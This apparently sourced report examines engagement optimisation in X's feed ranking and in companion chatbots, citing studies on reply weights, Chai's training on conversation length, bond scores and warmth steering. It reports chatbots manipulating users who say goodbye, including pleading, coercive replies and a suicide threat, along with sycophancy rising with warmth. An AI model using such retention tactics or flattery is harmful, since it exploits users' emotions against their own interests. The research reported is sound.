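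Most of users' interactions were likes and reposts, and many of these went to posts that shared their values. The clash appeared in their replies, which often went to posts that conflicted with their values. The values in those posts resembled the ones the algorithm then amplified. Users had not simply followed people they disagreed with. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises the result as people being more likely to engage with content they disagree with, which is too broad because the finding is about replies.

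Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but a rough calculation suggests how they could still steer a feed. If all the other interactions were likes and the 2023 weights still applied, then out of 100 interactions, replies would contribute 6.8 × 13.5, or about 92 points, and likes 93.2 × 0.5, or about 47. Replies would supply two thirds of the total, or about 42% with the August 2026 weight of 5. Both shares are too high, because some of the other interactions were reposts, which count for more than likes. Nobody outside the company knows which weights X used in the autumn of 2024.

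Epstein and colleagues' study was observational. They inferred the loop from a pattern across users, without changing anyone's replies or the weight X gave them. A highly controversial post might produce a similar pattern if it attracted replies from everyone and spread widely for some other reason. The published weights make the loop more believable because they confirm that X rewards a predicted reply far more than a predicted like. Settling the question would require varying the reply weight at random between users, which only X can do.

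The gap between the parties is harder to interpret. The algorithm promoted clashing posts to supporters of both parties, but the amplified content was more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. In their article, the researchers attribute this to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to, which gives the algorithm a stronger signal to learn from. Ziv Epstein, the first author, was less certain when he spoke to 404 Media, saying there might simply be more right-wing content on X. That would be enough to produce a gap, because if the algorithm promoted posts about tradition and security equally to everyone, readers who care less about those values would get a worse match even if the system had learned nothing from their replies.

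A separate experiment supports the idea of a general tilt. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved people's political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Users who had seen the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. A "Following" feed therefore reflects the algorithm's past influence as well as what the person wanted. If anything, this would make Epstein and colleagues underestimate the mismatch.

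A feed that clashes with its reader's values is not necessarily bad for the reader. Some people want to know what the other side thinks, and Epstein told 404 Media that a feed made up only of agreeable values would be "a very scary and dark reality". How closely a feed matches a person's stated values is also a proxy for benefit, though X was not optimising for it. The study provides fairly good evidence that a reply is a poor sign of agreement, and that a system that treats a reply as a request for more will often misjudge what the user wants.

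### X's change to the reply predictor

X had already changed the formula by the time the paper came out. In July 2026 Nikita Bier, then the company's head of product, announced a boost for posts by *mutuals*, people who follow each other. Bier explained that the algorithm had been missing information about mutuals, so friends appeared less often in the replies, which felt like "a battleground with people you don't recognize" (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*).

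On 18 August, Bier, whom the press was by then calling X's former head of product, responded to the study more directly. According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, he wrote that the findings were no longer true. But he conceded that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts that provoke anger to get a reaction, and that X knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. He said X had since given the predictor "a 15x boost" for friends' posts, which had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

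The change in the code is smaller than the phrase suggests. JOPR found that when an original post comes from a mutual, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, raising it fourfold to 20. In the hypothetical case, the friend's photograph would rise from 0.125 to 0.5 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.005, or 0.200, well above the stranger's sneer at 0.120.

The boost works by crowding out strangers' posts. A reply to a stranger still carries ten times the weight of a like, so a stranger's irritating post scores as much as before, but friends' posts now take more of the 35 places. A user with few mutuals therefore gets little protection. The boost also rewards friends for being provocative, since it multiplies the chance of a reply, whatever the reply's tone. If the sneer came from a mutual, its score would be 0.5 × 0.02 + 20 × 0.03 = 0.610, three times that of the photograph. X assumes that people argue less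 nastily with their friends, which is plausible but isn't something the formula measures.

Bier's post gave no data and didn't define ragebait. Neither 404 Media nor Engadget reported a test by anyone outside X, and Engadget's writer said only that his own feed suggested otherwise. Outsiders can confirm from the code that the boost exists, and they can run parts of the ranking system themselves, as X's Keith Coleman told TechCrunch in a report that Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reproduces. But they can't measure the effect on ragebait from the code alone. Narayanan pointed out in 2023 that studying how a feed and its users influence each other over time takes experiments or records of real feeds. Epstein and colleagues' browser extension could supply such records, but they collected theirs almost two years before the boost.

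X has continued to adjust the formula. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, describes a later version in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. The weight of a like had risen to 0.708, and that of "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. If the basic reply weight is still 5, posts A and B now score 0.167 and 0.164 before any discount, so the photograph leads slightly without the friendship bonus. X had also begun to label posts that ask for replies. According to X's description, predicted replies to a labelled post do not count towards its rank, though Mick could not confirm that this rule was switched on. The label is aimed at authors who exploit a public weight by asking for replies, so it may well miss a sneering post that doesn't ask for them.

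### Asking readers about each post

Smitha Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users directly whether they wanted to see certain posts, instead of inferring it from values. They report the results in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025). Their preregistered audit surveyed 806 users in February 2023, shortly before Twitter published its weights. A browser extension collected about ten posts from the top of each user's algorithmic feed and about ten that the user would have seen in a purely chronological feed of followed accounts. Users then answered questions about each post, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. Because the same users rated both sets of posts, differences in mood or politics between users could not explain differences between the sets.

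Overall, users slightly preferred the posts the algorithm chose, but for political posts they preferred the chronological selection. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% contained hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents.

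Across everything people read, ranking by predicted engagement satisfied them slightly more than ranking by time. It failed only on political posts, where people are most likely to react to something they would rather not have seen. A company that looked only at average satisfaction could miss this failure as long as political posts made up a minority of the feed.

In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues pooled each user's posts from both feeds and ranked them by the user's own answers about what they wanted to see. The re-ranked feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility towards opponents than the algorithm's feed, although the researchers had thought people might still choose hostile posts on reflection. The drawback was that it also favoured posts from the user's own political side.

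Nobody used the re-ranked feed, so the analysis cannot show whether people would have liked it after a month or kept opening the app. The choice was also limited to about twenty posts per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had already selected. Later systems go further, such as the one by Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), which lets users set weights on their own values. The audit's main contribution was to show that what users said they wanted, when researchers asked them directly, differed from what Twitter had inferred from their behaviour.

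### How time spent can rise as benefit falls

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports Musk's announcement that X is developing models to predict viewing time and completed reading. The August code already gave 0.004 points per predicted second, so two minutes and five seconds of predicted reading would earn as much as a like predicted with certainty.

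Measuring reading time avoids one fault of counting replies, because it gives no extra weight to posts that start arguments. But people also linger over posts they wish they had scrolled past. Narayanan noticed in 2023 that Twitter's formula did not appear to use these pauses. He considered that an advantage, and compared such lingering to rubbernecking at an accident.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modelled this problem in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). They assume that the company sincerely wants to make its users happy but can observe only their behaviour. Each user has two sets of preferences. Reflective preferences depend on what a post is worth compared with other uses of the time, while impulsive preferences depend on how tempting it is right now. When acting on impulse, the user keeps scrolling whether or not they would choose to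 on reflection.

A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows what follows. Suppose that a session begins with ten worthwhile posts, each worth 2 units more than the time it takes. After that nothing is worth reading, and every further post costs 1 unit of wasted time. The reflective side would stop at ten. But after each post there is a chance p that the next one is tempting enough to keep the user going. The expected number of extra posts is p + p² + p³ + …, which adds up to p/(1 − p), so:

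posts viewed = 10 + p/(1 − p)

benefit = 20 − p/(1 − p)

| Chance that the next post tempts the user (p) | Posts viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.90 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 34 | −4 |

Every step down the table looks like an improvement in the company's records. Sessions more than triple in length while the benefit disappears.

Longer sessions can be good for the user in this model. If the company finds five more worthwhile posts and leaves p at 0.50, the user views 16 posts and the benefit rises to 30 − 1 = 29. If the company instead reaches 16 posts by making the original feed more tempting, with p at about 0.86, the benefit is 14. The log shows 16 posts in both cases. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan make the general point that whether more engagement means more happiness depends on which feature of the content the company changed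 to get it, and that the engagement figure does not show which feature changed.

In their model, a user who knows that a session will leave them worse off does best not to open the app. Engagement can therefore climb steadily and then stop when the user quits "cold turkey"; in the example, the count goes from 29 to 34 and then to zero. A company that tracks *retention*, the share of users who come back, would notice only after the benefit had been falling for a long time, and only if users foresaw that they would be worse off and managed to act on it, which people with a strong habit often do not.

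### What engagement gets right

Behaviour is still some evidence of what users want. People like to present themselves well in surveys, and someone who asks for foreign news may be content with football. A reply or a copied link takes more effort than a like, so it is less likely to be accidental. Some users enjoy arguing and would happily answer the stranger's sneer. Ranking also had some value in the studies by Milli and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues, which compared it with a chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the ranked results in one study and used the site more in the other.

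Netflix provides better evidence for the proxy than any social network does. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), Kevin Zielnicki and colleagues used chance variation in what Netflix displayed to estimate how much people watched recommended titles because they were shown them and how much because the titles suited them. They calculated that replacing Netflix's recommender with an older standard method would reduce viewing by 4%, and that recommending whatever was popular would reduce it by 12%. Most of the gain came from matching titles to the right people, and it was largest for titles of middling popularity.

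The same title draws more viewing when the system shows it to people whose past choices resemble it, as one would expect if viewing reflects taste. If viewing depended only on prominent placement, a service could raise it by pushing any title to anybody, and hours watched would be no evidence of what viewers wanted.

The estimates still measure only viewing. A 12% loss of viewing does not imply a 12% loss of enjoyment, and could be a gain if some of those hours came at the expense of sleep. A system that learned which viewers cannot resist a cliffhanger would also be matching titles to people very effectively. In the model of Kleinberg and his colleagues, good matching can serve either set of preferences, and an experiment that records only viewing does not show which.

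Netflix has a second signal that most feeds lack, because its members pay every month and can cancel. They usually think more carefully about cancelling than about watching one more episode. Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt, two Netflix executives, reported in 2015 that increases in viewing were strongly correlated with members staying subscribed. This is decent evidence that what Netflix members watch on impulse mostly matches what they want on reflection, though some people keep paying out of inertia. A user of X who pays nothing makes no such monthly decision, and returning the next day takes only a tap on the phone.

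## Companion chatbots: conversation length, bond scores and goodbyes

Unlike a feed, which ranks other people's posts, a companion chatbot writes its own messages. Optimising it for engagement can therefore change what it tells a user, including how it replies when the user wants to leave. Companies earn money from these apps through subscriptions, adverts and in-app purchases, all of which tend to grow with use. The best-documented early example is Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters.

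### How Chai trained for longer conversations

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai made its chatbot more engaging. The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is long out of date, so the results describe an earlier generation of chatbots. Chai had trained it further on novels because ordinary conversation data made it bland. To get the app to pick the most engaging reply at each turn, the researchers needed examples of engaging and unengaging replies. Paying people to rank tens of thousands of replies would have been slow and expensive, so they labelled replies by what users did next.

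They called these *pseudo-labels* because nobody had judged the replies. In the main version, a reply counts as engaging if the user sends at least K more messages after it. With K = 1, one more message is enough. With K = 2, in a conversation with ten chatbot replies, the first eight count as engaging and the last two do not. Another label counted a reply as engaging if the user did not press the app's retry button, which asks for a different reply.

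A small reward model learned to predict these labels from the recent conversation and a proposed reply. In the live app, GPT-J wrote four candidate replies and the user saw the one with the highest predicted score (best-of-n selection with n = 4). Generating sixteen candidates lengthened conversations by about another 14%, but Chai stayed with four because more candidates cost more and slowed the replies.

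Chai tested each version on random groups of users. The researchers report that conversations grew by up to 70% and that retention after 30 days rose by more than 30%. Their abstract describes the longer conversations as translating into the higher retention, but the two figures come from different set-ups. The 30-day experiment compared three reward models with having none:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
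|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in 100 new users were still active on day 30 without a reward model, a 30% rise would raise that to 13.

A company that chose its reward model by conversation length alone would have picked the one with the smallest gain in retention. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two rows is probably not due to chance, though it comes from one experiment. A likely reason is that pressing retry is a fairly direct complaint, while a user might send another message to express interest, answer a question or object to what the chatbot just wrote.

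Chai also asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars. A reward model trained to identify four-star replies lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. The replies users rated highest were apparently not the ones that kept them talking. However, 84% of ratings were four stars, which left the model little to learn from.

Irvine and colleagues argued that a social chatbot exists to be engaging and entertaining, and assumed that people who enjoy themselves will talk for longer and come back. They measured conversation length, retries, ratings and retention, but not loneliness, mood, sleep or any other part of well-being, so the experiments cannot show whether the extra conversation benefited users.

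Under the main label, a good ending also counts as a failure. If a user writes that it is time to sleep, the chatbot wishes them good night and the user leaves, that reply gets a 0 because no message followed it. If the chatbot had instead mentioned a secret and the user had asked what it was, the reply would have got a 1 under K = 1. A reward model trained on millions of endings could therefore learn to give higher scores to replies that keep people from leaving. This is a prediction from the method, since the researchers did not report how their chatbot handled goodbyes.

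### What companies have disclosed since

Chai's later publications still measure success by use. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), on combining several smaller models in one chatbot, acknowledges that retention may not match what is "of true interest". It then substitutes the average time spent per visiting user, which also measures use. In a June 2025 press release, the company, which now writes its name as CHAI, was still promoting training methods that led to more engaging conversations and longer 30-day retention (CHAI, 2025). By July 2026 it was reporting annual revenue of $100 million. Its founder, William Beauchamp, said he believed the version Apple was then reviewing was the safest yet (CHAI, 2026).

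*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is Meta's fuller account of the characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was to increase engagement, measured by how regularly people use the chatbots and how much each active user does. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared replies by how engaging they were. User behaviour played a smaller part because it was noisy. The team trained models to predict whether a user would send another message within ten minutes or give a thumbs up, and used these predictions to select training examples.

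Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement in week-long A/B tests; the exception was version 12. A reward model based on users' conversations rated its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%, but use per active user fell by 2.9%. Its replies had also become full of emojis. A second reward model, based on internal test conversations, rated version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time. The team now treats a large gap between the two rates, or a rate above 65%, as a warning.

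Gao, Schulman and Hilton produced this kind of over-optimisation in the laboratory, but here engagement takes the place of the true reward. Meta's engineers can use their safeguard to see when the reward model has stopped predicting engagement, but not when engagement has stopped tracking users' well-being, which the A/B tests did not measure.

### Bond scores

Companion apps can also encourage use by scoring the relationship. Users earn affection or relationship points that add up to levels, and higher levels unlock features. Each app sets its own rules, so there is no standard "daily bond score", and a level in one app has no fixed meaning in another.

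In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They chose these from a list of more than 130 because the apps had large user bases and let people customise their characters. In November 2025 a researcher recorded a scripted tour of each app, from signing up to paying for a subscription and cancelling it. Two researchers then separately annotated each recording.

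Replika, Linky and Paradot had relationship levels. Certain actions brought the user closer to the next level, which could unlock features such as more "intimacy" with the character. Paradot awarded relationship points, and the user once went up a level suddenly and without explanation. All three apps gave users in-app currency the first time they opened the app each day. A streak is a stricter version of the same idea, because it counts consecutive days of use and returns to zero after a missed day.

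A bond score can miss how much the conversations matter to the user. Suppose an app awards 1 point per message and 20 points for the first message of each day. One user has a single conversation of 100 messages every Sunday, about things that matter to her, and earns 120 points a week. Another sends five messages every morning to collect the bonus and earns 7 × 25 = 175. The second user appears to have the closer relationship, despite sending about a third as many messages. The owner could reverse the order by cutting the daily bonus to 5 points, which would change the scores to 105 and 70.

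Displaying a bond score changes what users do, and using it as a training reward would change the chatbot too, perhaps by teaching it to prompt whatever behaviour earns points. There is little public evidence that companies train on such scores. Nie and colleagues tried to predict five kinds of user behaviour: continuing the conversation, three emoji reactions and written feedback. None of these is a bond score, and neither are the labels in Chai's 2023 paper. A displayed score could still affect training indirectly, because Chai's main label would count a message that a user sent only to reach the next level.

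The levels were one of many ways the five apps encouraged use and spending. Rauh and colleagues recorded 276 instances of *dark patterns*, design choices that benefit the designer at the expense of the user's welfare. Linky put its daily reward on the subscription page, so users had to see the offer to collect it. Paradot told users it was storing memories of their conversations, then showed a sales pitch to anyone who tried to look at them. The count depends on judgement, and the annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a design was a dark pattern or ordinary marketing. The recordings cover only a new user's experience and do not measure how the designs affected anyone.

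Nomi had no levels, games or shops. Yet when the researchers told each app's character they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's reply was among the most pleading: "Wait, please don't go!" A company can evidently use the relationship to pressure users without scoring it. This was one message from one app, but it matches the findings of the larger study of goodbyes described below.

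*Gamifying intimacy* (Ge and Hu, 2025) examines the Chinese companion app XingYe, which combines tiers that users progress through with randomly drawn "gacha" rewards. Ge and Hu used the app for nine months and treated their own experience as data, a method called autoethnography. They argue that the app's design turns affection into something to quantify and achieve, and makes tending the relationship labour as well as leisure. Nine months is far longer than an app tour, and long enough to study how the levels feel to a user. But the study cannot show how typical their reaction was, or whether users would have been better off without the levels.

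### What happens when a user says goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in about 12% to 23% of conversations across three datasets. The share passed half among some of the longest conversations. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave while the app can still reply.

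To see how companion apps respond to a goodbye, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six of them. It exchanged four messages with a character, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two people classified them. Of the 1,000 replies from the five commercial apps, 37.4% contained at least one manipulative tactic. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies was manipulative.

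Flourish shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave when they say goodbye. The audit does not show why the other five apps so often tried to keep them. Chai did so at the lowest rate of the five, although it has the best-documented history of training for longer conversations. On several apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some of those may be clingy or possessive because their creators wrote them that way. A model can also learn dramatic farewells from fiction without any reward for engagement.

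In the next experiment, the researchers tested the tactics' effects by asking 1,161 American adults to talk for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later study, 1,137 other people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

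| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 70 |

All five replies kept people talking for longer than the neutral goodbye. The headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement comes from the "one more thing" hook, and is so large partly because people sent almost nothing after a neutral goodbye. The hook added between three and four messages and about 80 seconds. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so it does not need an established relationship.

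Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the extra engagement in the researchers' statistical analysis. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the hook. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words under every tactic, but none of the extra time, which fits short, irritated replies such as "Are you threatening me?" The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three quarters of them, the user repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% of users answered politely, some of them reassuring the chatbot. The evidence on motives is weaker than the evidence that the chatbot's replies worked, because the researchers assigned those replies at random but could only ask people afterwards how they had felt.

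Under Chai's main label with K = 1, an angry, polite or curious answer would equally mark the manipulative reply as a success.

Rewarding a chatbot for further messages gives it an incentive to prevent goodbyes, but a different proxy can lead it to end conversations too early. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live test of chatbots trained partly on a prediction of whether users would react to a message with a "love" emoji. The most strongly optimised version received 28% more of these reactions, but it also began to end conversations unnecessarily. Perhaps people often send a heart in reply to a warm goodbye, so the training may have rewarded the chatbot for saying goodbye.

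### How a longer session can lose a user

The coercive reply in the table produced about seven times as many further messages as the neutral one, but the average intention to stop using the app was also 28 points higher. Needy and pressuring replies also led to more messages and a higher intention to leave. A company that measures only the current session would count all three kinds of reply as improvements.

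A calculation shows how long the damage could stay hidden. Suppose a user sends 20 messages a day and has a 1% chance each day of quitting for good. If that chance stays constant, the user sends an expected 20/0.01 = 2,000 messages before quitting. Now suppose the chatbot answers each evening's farewell coercively, which adds 1.4 messages a day, roughly the difference in the experiment, but raises the daily chance of quitting to 1.2%.

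| | Neutral goodbye | Coercive reply |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in the first 7 days | 136 | 145 |
| Messages in the first 30 days | 521 | 542 |
| Users left after 30 days | 74% | 70% |
| Messages before quitting | 2,000 | 1,783 |

The coercive version wins on message counts in a week-long A/B test, and even in a month-long one, but eventually falls behind. Measuring retention after 30 days would reveal the problem, provided the company tested enough users to detect a four-point difference. In this example, the gain disappears once the daily chance of quitting exceeds 1.07%.

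De Freitas and colleagues measured intentions to quit rather than actual quitting, and people who read one unpleasant message about a fictional app may overstate how readily they would leave. It is still plausible that such messages make users more likely to quit, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid the crudest tactics.

That reason does not apply to the most effective tactic, the "one more thing" hook, which did not significantly raise the intention to leave or warn others, or the belief that the company should be legally liable. An A/B test would therefore favour the hook on session length and might show no loss of retention. How much harm it does is debatable. Friends do the same when saying goodbye, and an 80-second delay is minor if the chatbot really has something to add. The hook is harder to defend when the chatbot uses it every night on someone trying to go to sleep.

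### Inside longer relationships

The farewell experiments lasted minutes, while some users talk to the same character for years. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also took part in what the researchers called a diary study. They had a week to look back through their chats and share screenshots of important moments in response to 13 prompts, rather than keep a daily diary, according to a companion paper, *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026).

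Participants said the chatbots constantly asked follow-up questions. One man told his companion that he felt down, talked about it and said her words had helped. The conversation could have ended there, but the chatbot asked him to describe the feeling further. Training a chatbot to prolong conversations would be expected to produce this habit, because a question is an easy way to get another message. VoiceRank's summary of a podcast episode sponsored by Chai also attributes the habit to maximising engagement, but this is weak evidence. The participants also used general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the study had no information about how any company had trained its model.

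Conflict could also be profitable. One woman's companion blocked her during arguments, and she had to win him back. She quickly used up the app's daily allowance of free messages when they were fighting, and then had to pay for more.

In the most extreme case, a woman tried to break up with a character on Character.AI, and the chatbot replied that it would kill itself if she left. Another user had based the character on a figure from a book who had a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the role rather than an attempt to retain her. She said it frightened her so much that she was scared to try another relationship with an AI, so the threat harmed her and also drove away a customer.

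The study cannot show how common such behaviour is. Chen and Hiniker recruited participants partly by contacting people who had posted online about their relationships, saw only the excerpts participants chose to share, and had no comparison group. Several participants valued these relationships. One said his companion helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid.

Emotional pressure does not always drive people away. Another participant decided to delete her companion app after an exam because she no longer needed the support, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. When she logged in again several years later to find old chats for the study, the character told her it had missed her.

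## Does attachment to a chatbot bring well-being?

Someone who can't bring herself to delete a companion app is attached to it, but her reluctance doesn't show whether the attachment does her any good. A bond score rests on the assumption that closeness and benefit go together, which is reasonable because friendships between people usually benefit both. The most direct test of this assumption for chatbots is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users and measured the effects over a month.

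### Turning the warmth up and down

Kirk and colleagues used a *steering vector* to adjust the warmth of a single chatbot, so that they could assign the settings at random. Comparing users of a warm chatbot with users of a cold one would prove little, because people choose their chatbots.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every piece of the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector, v, is another list of the same length, which the researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model runs:

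new activations = old activations + λ × v

The multiplier λ sets how much of v is added to the activations. Suppose one activation is 0.8 and the matching entry in v is 0.3. With λ = 1 the activation becomes 1.1, with λ = 0.5 it becomes 0.95, and with λ = −1 it becomes 0.5. With λ = 0 the model behaves as usual.

To find v, the researchers collected nearly 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. The relationship-seeking replies contained humour, simulated emotion, claims of life experience, self-disclosure that increased as the conversation went on, and expressions of interest in the user. The researchers trained v so that adding it made such replies more likely and subtracting it made the formal, distant, relationship-avoiding replies more likely. They did not change the model itself, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B.

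Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models given only written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than 0.25.

The vector's warmer settings also made the model more *sycophantic*, meaning more likely to flatter users or agree with them against the evidence. Its sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% across a range somewhat wider than the one used in the trials. Part of what participants liked or disliked about the warm chatbots may therefore have been how readily they agreed.

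In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). They also randomised the topic (the participant's emotional and personal life, or UK policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey after a month without further contact.

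Participants in the main trial rated the chatbot after every conversation and answered questions about attachment every week. Before and after the month, they filled in standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social connection. The researchers combined the answers into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. The table compares people in the two warm settings with those in the two cold ones.

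| Outcome | Warm settings minus cold settings |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 points |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
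| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

The points are on scales from 0 to 100, and the health scores are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely people's scores spread around the average. If a company had built a bond score from sadness at parting, feeling understood and seeing the chatbot as a friend, the warm settings would have raised it considerably, with no detectable gain in health.

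### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but not always. A gambler may keep returning to a game that has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by the ratings of engagingness and likeability. They measured wanting mainly by separation distress, their term for how sad people felt each Friday that the week's conversations were over.

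In the first session, participants rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so more than half of the change came from people getting used to the colder chatbots. The warm ones lost only about 3 points in total and were still ahead at the end, so participants had tired of them slightly rather than come to dislike them.

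Even so, the change matters for training because developers usually collect people's preferences from single conversations, when a relationship-seeking chatbot has its largest advantage. A reward model trained on those preferences would overestimate how much users will value the same warmth a month later.

Separation distress, by contrast, rose by about 1.9 points a week across all settings, and the gap between the warmest and coldest settings widened by 1.2 points a week. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Losing a paid daily task may also have saddened some of them, but this applied equally at every setting, so it cannot explain the difference between warm and cold chatbots. Participants' feeling of being understood fell by an average of 1.7 points a week, and fell fastest with the warmest chatbots.

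The trial could not show whether wanting brings people back to an app, because the researchers paid participants to return every weekday. Suppose instead that people choose freely whether to open a companion app, and that each visit replaces something else worth 5 units of enjoyment, such as a phone call or an early night.

| Week | Visits | Enjoyment per visit | Total enjoyment | Gain over the alternative |
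|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 24 | 3 × (8 − 5) = 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 30 | 5 × (6 − 5) = 5 |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | 24 | 6 × (4 − 5) = −6 |

The number of visits doubles while enjoyment per visit halves. A bond score that adds points for each visit would rise throughout, and so would any measure of how often people return. Even a survey of total enjoyment would suggest an improvement between weeks 1 and 4, because the survey leaves out what the extra visits replaced.

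Kirk and colleagues also checked whether liking and wanting diverged within individuals. They fitted a trend in each measure for every participant and grouped people by whether the trends rose or fell. In 45% of participants both rose, in 18% both fell, and in 14% liking rose while wanting fell. The remaining 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers call a signal of dependency. There was one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who had a warm chatbot rather than a cold one. Among people who had both a warm chatbot and emotional conversations, the combination closest to a real companion app, there was one extra case for every 11 people, compared with those who had neither.

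"Dependency" is a strong word for this measure. It groups participants by the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell by half a point as their sadness rose by half a point is placed with someone in real difficulty. Participants were randomly assigned to settings, though, which supports the conclusion that something about the warm chatbots made this pattern more common.

The researchers also measured attachment by what people did, not only by what they reported. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a choice between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing at once. Pay was fixed, so participants were not paid for the extra time a goodbye took. In the month-long trial, 44% said goodbye. The odds were about twice those in the single-session trial, which implies that roughly 28% said goodbye there. People who said goodbye had also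 reported more separation distress than people who did not, 66 points against 36.

But a goodbye was not a reliable sign of affection. People with the coldest chatbot also said goodbye often, and 16% of them felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings. Warm and cold chatbots did not differ significantly overall. An app that counted each goodbye as evidence of a bond would have scored the coldest chatbot too highly.

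### Why moderate warmth scored highest

Kirk and colleagues plotted the effects of a chatbot's warmth as *dose-response curves*, which in pharmacology show how an effect changes with the amount of a drug. Engagingness, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and the intention to seek AI companionship all rose from the cold settings to a peak at λ = 0.5, then fell at λ = 1. The researchers compare the fall to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A chatbot that gushes or claims to have had a childhood may remind users that it is a machine.

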